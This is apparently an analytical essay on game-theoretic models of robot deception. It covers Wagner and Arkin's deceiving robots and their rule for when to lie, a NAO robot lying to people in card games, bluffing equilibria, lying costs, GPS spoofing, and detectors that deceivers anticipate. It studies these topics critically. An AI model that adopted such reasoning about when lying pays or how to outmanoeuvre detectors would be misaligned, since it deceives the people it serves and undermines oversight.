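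The hider escaped in 15 of 20 trials. Against a seeker that searched at random, it would escape about 13 times on average, and 15 or more times roughly 30% of the time, so the total is weak evidence that the false trail helped. But the hider escaped in all 13 trials in which it produced the intended signal, which would happen by luck only about once in 200 attempts. In the other seven, it knocked over the wrong markers and was found five times. The hider did not produce the signal reliably, but when it did, the seeker followed it, as programmed.

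### A seeker that expects a false trail

None of these seekers considers why a clue is there. In the robot trials, the intended signal always pointed to a corridor where the hider wasn't. A seeker that knew this would rule out that corridor and choose between the other two, so the hider would escape only half the time. With only two corridors, the same seeker would find the hider every time, because it would always be in the corridor the signal didn't point to.

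An equilibrium analysis would let both the hider and the seeker adjust their strategies. If clues are free and the hider fully controls them, it can guarantee an escape rate of two-thirds by choosing among three corridors at random and placing clues independently of that choice. The seeker can keep the rate from exceeding two-thirds by ignoring the clues and searching at random. The equilibrium escape rate is therefore two-thirds, and false trails gain the hider nothing. The rates of 78% and 95% show how much the hider can gain when seekers trust the clues.

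Wagner and Arkin note that the deceiver may know the tracks are fake, the other party may know that the deceiver knows, and so on without end. They say they did not explore modelling by the party being deceived. They also tested only single encounters, so that the experiment would not become a contest between learning algorithms.

The rule for when to deceive has the same omission. It uses payoffs but not the prior or the frequency of bluffing, even though whether deception benefits one robot depends on how many others are deceiving. Under this rule, every weak robot in the guard-robot game should deceive. If they all advanced as strong robots do, the party would learn nothing from an advance. It would challenge, and each weak robot would get −1 instead of 0.

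### Five standard games

Wagner and Arkin checked the rule against intuition by applying it to five games in which each party either cooperates or does not. In the game of chicken, cooperating means taking the safe action.

| Game | Each party's payoff if both cooperate | Lone cooperator, other party | Each party's payoff if neither cooperates | α | β | Deception warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
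| Cooperative | 12 | 6, 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competitive | 6 | 0, 12 | 6 | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust | 12 | 0, 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8 | 0, 12 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken | 8 | 4, 12 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes/No |

The verdicts are meant to match how people behave. Teammates rarely deceive each other, for instance, while poker players do so constantly. Wagner and Arkin call this preliminary support and say confirming it would take psychological experiments.

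The trust game and chicken have the same α and β in the manuscript's table but different verdicts. The formulas do give 1.0 and 0.2 for both sets of payoffs, so the numbers are not misprints. This game of chicken therefore fails the conflict condition just as the trust game does, and its verdict should also be "No". "Yes/No" makes sense only for chicken games in general. Wagner and Arkin explain that deception becomes warranted when the risky action has a much higher payoff than the safe one. For example, both parties might get 4 if they both play safe and 0 if they collide, while a lone risk-taker gets 12 and the party that gives way gets 1. β then falls to about −0.36, and the game meets the conflict condition.

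The table does little to justify the particular thresholds. Any β threshold between −0.8 and 0.2 would produce the same answers, and β alone is enough to sort the games. An earlier manuscript of *Acting Deceptively* set the α threshold at 0.66 and still marked the competitive game "Yes", although that game's α is only 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.49 removes the contradiction. Wagner and Arkin describe both thresholds as constants to set for each application, so a designer would have to find suitable values.

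Deception requires that a signal can change the other party's action, but α measures only how much that action matters to the robot. In the competitive game and the prisoner's dilemma, each party earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so a false promise to cooperate would not change a self-interested partner's choice. To change it, the robot would have to mislead the partner about the partner's own payoffs, which the induced matrix allows in principle.

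In the trust game, by contrast, the partner's best action depends on what it expects the robot to do. A robot that is not going to cooperate gets 8 if its partner wrongly expects cooperation and 4 if the partner knows the truth. Deception can therefore benefit this robot, contrary to the rule's recommendation. The recommendation is still reasonable for a robot that can choose its action, because it would get 12 by cooperating honestly.

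### Who gains from a lie

Some lies help the listener, although the conflict condition rests on the claim that two parties who want the same thing can always rely on the truth. A standard classification sorts lies by their effects on the liar and the listener. *Evolution of honesty in higher-order social networks* (Kumar, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2021) presents it through a game devised by Erat and Gneezy. A sender sees the roll of a die and reports a number to a receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then names a number. If it is the number rolled, both get 0. Otherwise, the sender gets s and the receiver gets r.

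| Type of lie | Sender's payoff s | Receiver's payoff r |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, or "black" | Positive | Negative |
| Altruistic white | Negative | Positive |
| Mutually beneficial, or "Pareto white" | Positive | Positive |
| Spiteful | Negative | Negative |

The sender can tell the truth or lie, and the receiver can believe the message or not. A receiver that disbelieves a true message always names a wrong number. One that disbelieves a lie picks among five other numbers, four of them wrong, so the parties expect 4/5 of s and r. Applying Wagner and Arkin's formulas to this game gives an α of about 0.76 for every type of lie and

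β = 2rs ÷ (r² + s²).

The procedure produces neither mutually beneficial nor altruistic lies. Mutually beneficial lies, which leave both parties better off if the receiver believes them, make β positive, so the conflict condition excludes them. Altruistic lies can satisfy the condition because the sender loses when the receiver gains, but a robot that maximises its own payoff would not tell them.

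The formula can also, oddly, permit a selfish lie while rejecting a less harmful one that benefits the robot just as much. If the robot gains 10 and the receiver loses 10, β is −1 and the lie passes. If the receiver loses only 1 instead, β is about −0.2 and the lie fails. This happens because β compares the sizes of the two parties' payoffs. In game theory, multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change that player's choices, but here it can change whether a lie passes. The thresholds therefore require both parties' payoffs to be on a common scale, such as money or points.

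Kumar and colleagues find that selfish and altruistic lies each have only one equilibrium, in which the sender tells the truth and the receiver believes the message, each with probability 1/6. A number picked at random would also be right one time in six, so the message gives the receiver no information. The outcome is the same in hide-and-seek when the seeker expects false trails. For mutually beneficial lies, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender always lies and the receiver always believes the lie.

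### Rescue robots and helpful lies

Wagner and Arkin suggest that a search-and-rescue robot may need to deceive a panicking victim to calm them or win their cooperation. Whether their rule allows this depends on how the designer sets the victim's payoffs. Suppose the robot gets 10 if the victim stays still and −10 if the victim runs, whatever it tells them. If the victim's payoffs reflect survival, they are also 10 for staying and −10 for running, so β is 1 and the rule forbids deception. If they reflect the victim's immediate desire to run, the signs reverse, so β is −1 and the rule permits deception.

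Wagner and Arkin write that a helpful robot's goals generally would not conflict with a patient's but sometimes do. On this reading, the robot's lie goes against the patient's present wishes but serves their longer-term interests, so a single payoff number cannot represent both. In *The Ethics of Robotic Deception*, Arkin adds the care of people with dementia as a possible case. He observes that such deception may be defensible by its consequences, but that Kantian ethics treats lying as wrong in itself. He leaves open whether robots should be able to deceive at all.

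In *Lies and Deception*, Wagner later extended the approach to spoken lies. He separates prosocial lies, which benefit the listener, from deceptive lies, which benefit the liar at the listener's expense. He also gives the robot a disposition that transforms the payoff matrix before the robot chooses. An egoistic robot uses its own payoffs, while an altruistic robot replaces them with its partner's and can therefore choose a lie that lowers its own payoff.

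Wagner tested this with a NAO, a small humanoid robot, in a card game. The robot looked at a playing card, a person guessed whether it was red or black, and the robot announced whether the guess was right without showing the card. In the cooperative version, both gained 10 points if the person then believed the guess was right and lost 10 otherwise. In the competitive version, the robot's points had the opposite sign from the person's. Wagner ran twenty rounds for each combination of game and disposition, and a coin toss decided each guess.

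In the cooperative game, both the altruistic and the egoistic robot lied whenever the guess was wrong and never when it was right. In the competitive game, the altruistic robot did the same, while the egoistic robot lied whenever the guess was right. These results match Wagner's predictions in every round, but they follow directly from maximising the transformed payoffs, because the person had no decision to make after hearing the robot. One line of the results also conflicts with the rules. It gives the altruistic robot 10 points a round in the competitive game and the person −10, although lies that please the person should produce the reverse.

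A second version let the person challenge the announcement. If the person caught a lie, they gained 20 extra points and the robot lost 20. A mistaken challenge lost the person 20 points and left the robot with 30. People in orange uniforms challenged 80% of the time and people in green 20%. The person knew the card and always guessed correctly, so the robot had to decide each time whether to deny a correct guess. One robot learned to predict challenges from the uniform, another learned about each person separately, and a third assumed that everyone challenged half the time.

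| Robot's model of the person | Lies to people in orange | Lies to people in green | Robot's total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the uniform | 25% | 92% | −160 |
| Learned for each person separately | 50% | 92% | −220 |
| Assumed a 50% chance of a challenge | 100% | 100% | −240 |

The robot that used uniforms lied least to the people most likely to catch it, and it lost the fewest points. Each robot played only 24 rounds, six with each of four people, so the gap between the two learning robots in the orange column is three lies. Wagner also set the challenges in advance, choosing them at random at the rate for each uniform. The people in green therefore kept accepting most of the robot's announcements, although it lied to them in 11 of 12 rounds.

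## Bluffing when a false signal is costly or can be exposed

The guard-robot game is small enough that we can calculate exactly how often weak robots should bluff and how the approaching party should respond. One robot in five is strong. A weak robot loses 1 unit of payoff by advancing, while a strong robot loses nothing. The party should retreat only if it thinks the chance that the robot is strong is at least one third.

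### Solving the guard-robot game

The game has no separating equilibrium, in which strong and weak robots would make different moves. If only strong robots advanced, the party would retreat from every robot that advanced. A weak robot would then advance too, getting 2 instead of the 0 it gets by staying. The opposite arrangement, in which only weak robots advance, also fails because the party would retreat from robots that stay, and a weak robot would get 3 by staying but −1 by advancing.

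In a pooling equilibrium, both types make the same move. They cannot both always advance, because the party would then challenge every advance and a weak robot would do better to stay. Whether both types could always stay depends on what the party would believe about a robot that advanced unexpectedly, which is discussed below.

This leaves the semi-separating case, in which strong robots always advance and weak ones sometimes do. Let q be the probability that a weak robot advances and r the probability that the party retreats from an advance. If the party strictly preferred to retreat from an advance, every weak robot would advance, and if it strictly preferred to challenge, none would. The party must therefore be indifferent, which means that its posterior is exactly one third:

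0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8q) = 1/3, so q = 0.5.

A weak robot that sometimes advances and sometimes stays must be indifferent too. Staying reveals its weakness, so the party challenges and the robot gets 0. Advancing must also be worth 0:

2r − (1 − r) = 3r − 1 = 0, so r = 1/3.

Weak robots thus advance half the time, and the party retreats from one advance in three. Out of 100 robots, 20 strong ones and 40 weak ones advance, and the other 40 weak ones stay. A strong robot gets 3 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 5/3 by advancing and only 1 by staying, so it has no reason to stop advancing.

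Weak robots gain nothing on average by bluffing. One bluff in three succeeds and gains the robot 2, while each of the other two loses it 1, so a weak robot averages 0, the same as if the party knew its type. Strong robots and the party are worse off because of the bluffing. If no weak robot ever advanced, a strong robot would get 3 instead of 5/3, and the party would gain 1 from each of the 80 weak robots in every 100, an average of 0.8. In equilibrium, the party gains 1 from each of the 40 weak robots that stay and breaks even overall on the other 60 robots, an average of 0.4.

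The party could also earn 0.4 by ignoring the robots' moves and challenging all of them, so the bluffing makes the signal worthless to the party. Strong robots still benefit from the signal, because each would get only 1 if the party challenged every robot.

### Raising the cost of a bluff

Suppose that advancing costs a weak robot c instead of 1. The party's indifference condition does not contain c, so weak robots still bluff half the time. The weak robot's condition becomes 3r − c = 0, so the party retreats with probability c/3.

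| Weak robot's cost of advancing | Weak robots that bluff | Party retreats from an advance | Strong robot's payoff | Party's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1/3 | 5/3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 50% | 2/3 | 7/3 | 0.4 |
| More than 3 | 0% | Always | 3 | 0.8 |

A higher cost makes the party more willing to trust an advance, which restores the weak robot's incentive to bluff. Strong robots benefit because they face fewer challenges. Bluffing stops, and the equilibrium becomes separating, only when the cost passes 3, because an advance then costs more than even a certain retreat is worth. A regulator that fined bluffing robots would see no change in the number of bluffs until the fine was large enough to end them.

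The bluffing rate does depend on the party's stakes and the mix of robots. If the party lost 3 instead of 2 from a mistaken challenge, it would retreat whenever the chance of strength was at least one quarter, and weak robots would bluff 75% of the time. If the loss stayed at 2 but only one robot in ten were strong, weak robots would bluff about 22% of the time, because more frequent bluffing would make an advance unconvincing.

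When more than a third of robots are strong, the party retreats unless something lowers its estimate of the chance that the robot it faces is strong, and strong and weak robots can pool by choosing the same action. With a prior of 0.5 and the original cost of 1, in one equilibrium every robot advances, the party retreats, and a weak robot gets 2. The weak robot has no reason to stay if the party would take staying as a sign of weakness. In another equilibrium, every robot stays, the party still retreats, and a weak robot gets 3. Weak robots don't need to bluff in this equilibrium because there are already enough strong robots to deter the party.

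### Beliefs about a move nobody makes

At the original prior of 0.2, there is also a pooling equilibrium in which every robot stays, though it is worse for the robots. The party challenges every robot, so strong robots get 1 and weak ones get 0. Bayes' rule does not determine what the party would believe after an advance, because no robot advances. If the party would still put the chance that an advancing robot is strong below one third, it would challenge, and no robot could gain by advancing.

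Game theorists have proposed several restrictions on such beliefs, which Sobel surveys. All of them ask which types could gain from the unexpected move, and they give different answers here:

- The intuitive criterion gives no probability to a type that would lose from the move however the receiver responded, as long as some other type could gain. A weak robot could gain by advancing if the party retreated, so the criterion allows the party to suspect weakness.
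- Divinity compares the responses that would make the move worthwhile for each type. A strong robot loses nothing by advancing, even if the party challenges, whereas a weak one needs the party to retreat. The odds of strength must therefore be at least as high as in the prior. This still allows a belief of 0.2, and the party would challenge.
- Condition D1 gives all the probability to the type with the widest range of worthwhile responses, which is the strong robot. The party would then retreat from an advance, strong robots would start advancing, and the pooling equilibrium would fail.

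Only D1 rules out every equilibrium except the semi-separating one. D1 is demanding, because the party must work out which kind of robot had more to gain from a move the party has never seen. If the cost of advancing exceeds 3, the intuitive criterion is enough, because a weak robot could not gain from advancing however the party responded.

### Honest signals that cost something

Strong guard robots lose nothing by advancing, but even honest senders usually have to give something up to send a signal. Able workers in Spence's model spend years in education to prove their ability, and Sobel gives the example of a strong deer that grows extra-large antlers. These signals are credible because weaker types would find them harder to produce.

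Suppose that, instead of advancing, a guard robot can rev its motor for any length of time, which lowers a weak robot's payoff by 1 per second and a strong robot's by 0.5. A weak robot gains 3 more from a retreat than from a challenge, so it would rev for up to three seconds to make the party retreat. If the party retreats only from robots that rev for three seconds, a weak robot gains nothing by copying a strong one. A strong robot loses 1.5 by revving but still ends up with 1.5, more than the 1 it would get from a challenge.

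A strong robot may choose not to rev even if revving reduces its payoff less than a weak robot's. A retreat is worth only 2 more to a strong robot than a challenge, so if revving reduces its payoff by more than two thirds per second, it would rather fight than rev for three seconds. The single-crossing condition, the standard assumption in such models, excludes this case. Under this condition, if a lower type is just willing to send a stronger signal for a better response, every higher type strictly prefers to send it.

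In standard games that satisfy this condition, D1 selects the separating equilibrium with the least signalling. Every type except the lowest still signals more than it would if the receiver already knew its type. Sobel points out that the amount of signalling unreasonably depends on which types exist and not on how common they are. For example, able workers study just as long when one worker in a million has low ability as when half do, but they don't need to study to prove their ability when no workers have low ability.

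### Inflated claims

The lie itself may also reduce the sender's payoff. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives three reasons: someone may check the claim and impose a penalty, falsifying evidence takes effort, and people dislike lying. In repeated encounters, damage to the sender's reputation can be another reason.

Consider a delivery robot that reports its battery charge to a dispatcher. The charge t lies between 0, for empty, and 1, for full, and all values are equally likely. The dispatcher wants to assign a workload a equal to the charge, while the robot wants a workload that is higher by b. The robot claims a charge of x and suffers a loss of

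(a − t − b)² + k(x − t)²,

where k sets the cost of lying. Suppose that each charge leads to a different claim, so that the dispatcher can work back from the claim to the truth. A robot could then imitate one with slightly more charge. This would bring the workload closer to the one it wants, at the price of a bigger lie. Neither effect outweighs the other if claims rise with charge at the rate

dx/dt = b ÷ (k(x − t)).

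For claims to rise, x must be greater than t, so robots overstate their charge even though the dispatcher knows that they do. If an empty robot claims 0, the solution is

e^(−kx/b) = 1 − (k/b)(x − t).

When b and k both equal 1/4, a robot with a charge of 0.1 claims about 0.48, and the dispatcher correctly infers 0.1. If the robot truthfully claimed 0.1, the dispatcher would infer a charge of only about 0.005, so the robot has to lie and bear the penalty for lying even though the lie deceives nobody.

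Full separation is impossible, however, because robots run out of higher claims to make. In this example, robots with a charge below about 0.28 separate. All the others claim a full battery, and the dispatcher treats them as having the average charge of that group, about 0.64. Kartik shows that some pooling at the top remains however costly lying is, provided that the highest type would tell the truth if the receiver knew its type. Claims approach the truth and the pool shrinks as k grows, while the separating group disappears as k falls towards zero. If b is at least k + 1/4, there is an equilibrium in which claims convey nothing.

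Inflated reports can still help the dispatcher. When b and k are both 1/4, its average squared error is about 0.032, compared with 0.083 if it received no report and b² = 0.0625 if it let the robot choose its own workload. Kartik's numerical results suggest that when k is at least 1/4, the dispatcher does better by listening to the robot than by delegating to it, for every positive b. When lying carries no penalty, delegating is better whenever messages could be informative.

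Kartik extends the model to let the sender withhold information at no cost, for the case in which every sender wants to be taken for the highest type. The equilibrium with inflated claims still exists if the receiver takes silence as a sign of the lowest type. The same reasoning applies when lying is impossible. Suppose that robots can either show an accurate battery gauge or hide it. Fully charged robots show theirs, so the dispatcher lowers its estimate of the charge in those that don't. The next-fullest robots then gain by showing theirs, and so on down, until only robots with empty batteries have nothing to gain.

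### Penalties for untruth and for misleading

Kartik's sender can state its type exactly. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) considers a language too crude for that, in which a report can be true by the rules and still mislead. Suppose the rules require a robot to report its gauge reading, which depends on temperature as well as charge. The robot knows both its charge θ and the gauge's error x. A report of θ + x is truthful, but the receiver cannot tell how much of it is error.

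The model attaches separate penalties to untruth and to misleading. The robot's payoff is

receiver's estimate − (c/2)(report − gauge reading)² − (e/2)(estimate − θ)².

The coefficient c penalises departures from the gauge, and e penalises any gap between what the receiver believes and what the robot knows. The second penalty measures deception by comparing the receiver's belief with the truth, whereas Sobel's measure compares it with the beliefs that other signals would have produced.

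Let the charge θ and the gauge error x be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. With c = 1 and no penalty for misleading, the robot reports the gauge reading plus a constant 0.5. The receiver isn't misled by the constant because it can subtract it. This leaves the gauge reading, an equal mixture of charge and error, which explains 50% of the variance in charge. A higher c would shrink the constant but leave the error in the report.

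Now set e = 1 as well. Let B be the amount by which the receiver's estimate rises for each extra unit in the report. Bertomeu and Cheynel restrict attention to equilibria in which reports and estimates are linear, and in this case their equilibrium condition reduces to

B² + B − 1 = 0, so B ≈ 0.618.

The robot's best report is then about 0.618 + 1.171θ + 0.724x. It exaggerates the real variation in charge and filters out part of the gauge's error. The share of the variance that the receiver learns rises to

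1.171² ÷ (1.171² + 0.724²) ≈ 72%.

This improvement roughly triples the robot's expected penalties, from 0.125 to 0.382. The constant exaggeration also grows, from 0.5 to 0.618, because the receiver now responds more strongly to each unit in the report, which increases the robot's incentive to exaggerate.

Once misleading carries a penalty, a stricter penalty for untruth makes reports less informative, because the robot keeps closer to the faulty gauge. As c falls towards zero with e fixed, the receiver gets closer to learning everything the robot knows, but the exaggeration and the expected penalties grow without limit. At exactly zero, the linear equilibrium conveys nothing, because the reports are no longer tied to the gauge and so have no fixed meaning. Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking the limit literally. To get nearly full information with the lowest expected penalties for the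 sender, they combine a very high penalty for misleading with a moderate one for untruth. In the example, c is then about 1, and the expected penalties approach 1.

Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider a penalty that depends on the product of the two gaps, so that an untrue report is penalized less if it does not mislead. Used alone, this penalty would let the receiver learn about 85% of the variance in the example, however large the penalty is. Added in the right proportion to the separate penalties, it can bring the sender's expected cost close to zero while the receiver learns nearly everything. However, the product can be negative, which would mean paying the sender for some reports, and they do not propose it as a literal schedule of fines.

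A penalty for misleading is also harder to apply than a penalty for false reports. An inspector can show that a report is false by comparing it with the gauge reading, but to show that it misled someone, the inspector must also know what the robot knew and what the receiver believed.

### When the receiver can investigate

Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, use the same kind of lying cost but let the receiver look for evidence. In one example, an attacker feeds false coordinates to a drone that navigates only by GPS. The attacker knows the drone's true position, between 0 and 1, and wants the drone to act as though it were b further along.

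They call a range of positions undeceivable if the drone ends up with the right answer at every point in it. This requires a different report for each position, so that the drone can work backwards, although nearly all the reports are false. A range is deceivable if the attacker sends the same message throughout it, so the drone learns only that it is somewhere in the range. As in Kartik's model, low positions separate and high positions pool. The reports that separate positions run out at

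1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b)).

This cut-off rises with the cost of lying relative to the conflict of interest, but it never reaches 1, so deception is always possible at some positions. With b = 1/8 and k = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3117. Zhang and Zhu say the attacker pools only above that point. But their equilibrium conditions also require the attacker to be indifferent between separating and pooling at the boundary, so pooling starts lower, at about 0.27.

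A pool can also split into smaller ones when the conflict of interest is small enough. With b = 1/8 and k = 1/64, the attacker always reports the far end of the range but words the message differently for positions below and above 1/4. The drone therefore learns which pool its position is in and can then investigate which half of that pool contains it. If the investigation is right 90% of the time, the drone's expected squared error falls from about 0.04 to 0.02.

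The attacker in this calculation does not adapt to the investigation. Zhang and Zhu's conditions for the attacker average the drone's two possible actions, weighted by the prior. However, evidence that is right 90% of the time would usually lead the drone to the action nearer the truth. The halved error therefore measures how much evidence helps against an attacker that does not expect it to be accurate.

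### Detectors that the sender expects

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) models a sender whose lies may be detected. A detector is more likely to raise an alarm after a lie than after a true message, and the sender knows both probabilities when choosing what to send. The paper applies the model to network security, where a defender can disguise decoy computers as real ones and real ones as decoys, and an intruder may notice signs of the disguise.

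A depot that sends out loaded robots and empty decoys poses the same problem. Each robot broadcasts "loaded" or "empty", and a thief guesses whether it is loaded. Loaded robots want the thief to think they are empty, and decoys want the thief to waste time on them, so any robot whose broadcast revealed its load would switch to the other message. Separation is therefore impossible. Suppose half the robots are loaded and the thief cares equally about both kinds of mistake. Pawlick and colleagues' formulas then give these results for two detectors with unequal error rates. The last row follows from the same equilibrium conditions if both types are equally truthful.

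| Detector | Alarm after a lie | Alarm after a truth | Broadcasts that are true | Thief guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 90% | 30% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Conservative | 70% | 10% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Equal error rates | 80% | 20% | From 20% to 80% | 80% |

With the aggressive detector, the thief believes any broadcast that sets off no alarm and disbelieves five in six of those that do. A truthful robot misleads the thief when a false alarm sounds and the thief acts on it, which happens 0.3 × 5/6 = 25% of the time. A lying robot also succeeds 25% of the time, either because no alarm sounds or because the thief ignores one. Most robots tell the truth because false alarms are frequent enough for truthful broadcasts to mislead the thief. The conservative detector misses 30% of lies instead of 10% and rarely raises a false alarm, so most robots lie.

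The thief does equally well in both cases, because a thief who knows that most broadcasts are false can assume the opposite of what they say. A detector can therefore make senders far more honest without leaving the receiver better informed. Pawlick and colleagues prove that aggressive detectors encourage truthful messages when both mistakes matter equally to the receiver. They also find numerically, without a general proof, that receivers do best when the detector's two error rates are equal.

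More surprisingly, a better detector can help the deceiver. Suppose that 80% of robots are loaded, and that misleading the thief is worth 10 to the depot for a loaded robot and 1 for a decoy. If the detector is right 70% of the time, an alarm is too weak to outweigh the prior, so the thief treats every robot as loaded. The depot misleads the thief only about decoys and expects 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 per robot. If the detector is right 90% of the time, the thief follows it and is wrong about one robot in ten of each type. The depot then expects

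0.1 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.82.

The thief also gains, guessing correctly 90% of the time instead of 80%. The depot benefits because the thief now sometimes misjudges the robots that matter most to the depot.

*Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017), an earlier summary of this work, reported that evidence always helps the deceived player and sometimes helps the deceiver. It also reported that evidence forces senders to be mostly truthful, whereas the later analysis finds the opposite for conservative detectors. All these models fix the detector's error rates, and *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019) states that neither player can control them. The results therefore do not cover a sender that learns to evade the detector or a receiver that retunes it.

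### Exposing a guard robot's bluff

Strong guard robots want the party to know their type, so Pawlick and colleagues' results do not carry over to them directly. The guard-robot game can still include a detector. Suppose that the party has a sensor that exposes a weak robot's advance with probability d and never gives a false alarm. It challenges every robot that the sensor exposes. To remain indifferent about the others, it must still give them a one-third chance of being strong:

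0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8q(1 − d)) = 1/3, so q = 0.5 ÷ (1 − d).

Weak robots therefore bluff *more* often as the sensor improves, until all of them bluff at d = 1/2. An advance that passes the sensor is more convincing because the sensor removes some bluffers, so more weak robots can bluff.

| Chance of exposure | Weak robots that bluff | Party retreats if no alarm sounds | Weak robot's payoff | Party's payoff |
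|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1/3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 67% | 4/9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 83% | 5/9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 100% | Always | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0% | Always | 0 | 0.8 |

The sensor benefits the party only if it exposes more than half of all bluffs. When it exposes between one half and two thirds, weak robots also benefit, because the party retreats from every robot that the sensor does not expose. Above two thirds, exposure is so likely that weak robots do better by not bluffing, and the types separate.

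A fine for exposed bluffs can produce separation with a less accurate sensor. At a 40% chance of exposure, a weak robot that advances averages at most 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, even if the party retreats whenever no alarm sounds. A fine of more than 2 per exposed bluff lowers that average by more than 0.8, to below zero, and so ends the bluffing. A smaller fine leaves 83% of weak robots bluffing, just as a smaller cost of advancing did without the sensor.

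## Free messages, with and without a binding policy

A weak guard robot that advances to look strong gives up some of its payoff to do so. Suppose instead that each robot stays put and either transmits "I am strong" or remains silent. Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending them doesn't directly reduce the sender's payoff and they bind nobody. The rest of the game is unchanged. A retreat is worth 3 to the robot, a challenge is worth 1 to a strong robot and 0 to a weak one, and the threshold for the party's belief is one third.

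### Why the party ignores the message

Robots of both types want the party to retreat, so each sends whichever message makes a retreat most likely. If "I am strong" worked better than silence, every robot would send it. In equilibrium, the party must therefore be equally likely to retreat after every message that robots use. The party's posterior probabilities that the robot is strong average to the prior of 0.2, so at least one message leaves that probability at 0.2 or below. The party challenges after that message, so it must challenge after all of them. The robot's expected payoff is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 and the party's is 0.4, the same as if robots could not send messages.

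An equilibrium in which messages carry no information is called babbling. Sobel points out that every cheap-talk game has one, even when both sides want the same thing. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender has no reason to choose them carefully, and the receiver is then right to ignore them. Free messages can carry information only if different types of sender want different actions from the receiver. Job applicants all want the higher wage whatever their ability, and guard robots all want the same response whatever their type, so free messages from either carry no information.

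### Vague messages that work

The delivery robot that reports its battery charge to a dispatcher is in a better position. As before, all charges t from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and the robot wants a workload b above the dispatcher's ideal of t, but exaggeration is now free. The robot's preferred workload rises with its charge, so a nearly empty robot does not want the workload of a full one.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in every equilibrium of such a game, the sender divides the range of possible types into intervals and reports only which interval contains its own type.

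Exact reports fail because small exaggerations are tempting. Let b be 0.1. If the dispatcher believed exact figures, a robot with a charge of 0.3 would claim 0.4 and get precisely the workload it wanted. With only two messages, "low" and "high", a robot that exaggerates may end up with far more work than it wants. Suppose the messages divide the range at x. The dispatcher assigns the average charge of each group, which is x/2 for "low" and (1 + x)/2 for "high". A robot with a charge of exactly x must be indifferent between the messages, so the workload it wants lies halfway between those two:

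x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], so x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3 and the workloads are 0.15 and 0.65. A robot with a charge of 0.2 wants a workload of 0.3. It truthfully reports that its charge is low because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

With more messages, the same calculation gives intervals that are each 4b wider than the one below. When b is 0.1, three intervals do not fit, because their total width would have to be more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. Three fit once b is below 1/12. When b is 1/4 or above, even two do not fit, and only babbling is left. Sobel and Crawford prove more generally, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, if the players coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals.

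Both sides benefit from the two vague messages. The dispatcher's average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it hears nothing. The robot's average loss is the dispatcher's error plus b², so the robot's loss falls from 0.093 to 0.041.

Babbling is still an equilibrium here. Restrictions on beliefs after unexpected messages cannot exclude it, because the robots can send every message at random, which leaves none unexpected. Sobel describes a different test, from his work with Ying Chen and Navin Kartik, which an equilibrium fails if the lowest type would rather be recognised. Under babbling, an empty robot wants a workload of 0.1 but gets 0.5, so it would rather admit that it is empty and get 0. With two messages it gets 0.15, which it prefers to 0. In this game, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

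Joseph Farrell's stricter test rejects every equilibrium. Robots with a charge above about 0.63 would gain from sending a new message, "my charge is at least 0.63", if the dispatcher took it literally, and robots with less charge would not want to send it. Sobel accepts Matthew Rabin's argument that this test rejects too much.

As Sobel observes, the robots can make every report true but incomplete by wording the two messages as "my charge is at most 0.3" and "my charge is above 0.3". If they swapped the wordings, every report would be a lie, but a dispatcher who knew about the swap would assign the same workloads. Whether the robots deceive does not depend on the wording. If the dispatcher reads every message as one of these two, no robot deceives in Sobel's sense, because the other message would have led the dispatcher to rule out the robot's true charge.

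Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh found, in work that Sobel surveys, that comparisons can be credible even when claims about a single quantity are not. Suppose a robot has two batteries with independent charges, and a dispatcher sets a workload for each. The robot wants each workload to be higher by b than the dispatcher does. If the robot reports that the left battery is fuller, the dispatcher assigns 2/3 to the left and 1/3 to the right, which are the average charges of the fuller and emptier batteries. The opposite report reverses the workloads. Because overstating one battery means understating the other, the bias cancels out, and the robot's gain from reporting truthfully is two thirds of the difference between the charges, whatever the size of b.

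### Fixing the policy in advance

Guard robots have no such common ground with the party, but they can do better if their manufacturer fixes their behaviour in advance. Suppose the manufacturer programs all its robots with the same rule, publishes the rule and cannot change it later. Strong robots always transmit "I am strong", and weak ones do so with probability q. As in the costly game, the party is willing to retreat when it receives this signal only if q is at most 0.5.

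The manufacturer's best choice is therefore q = 0.5. After a transmission, the party is then indifferent between challenging and retreating, and the standard assumption is that it retreats, which favours the robot. Out of 100 robots, 60 transmit and the party retreats from all of them. The other 40 are silent, weak and challenged. A robot's expected payoff is therefore 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. This result barely depends on the assumption about ties, because if weak robots transmitted 49% of the time, the party would strictly prefer to retreat and robots would still average about 1.78.

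| Arrangement | Weak robots that signal | Party retreats from a signal | Robot's average payoff | Party's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free message, no policy | Any share | Never | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Advance that costs weak robots 1, no policy | 50% | One time in three | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| Free message, honest policy | 0% | Always | 0.6 | 0.8 |
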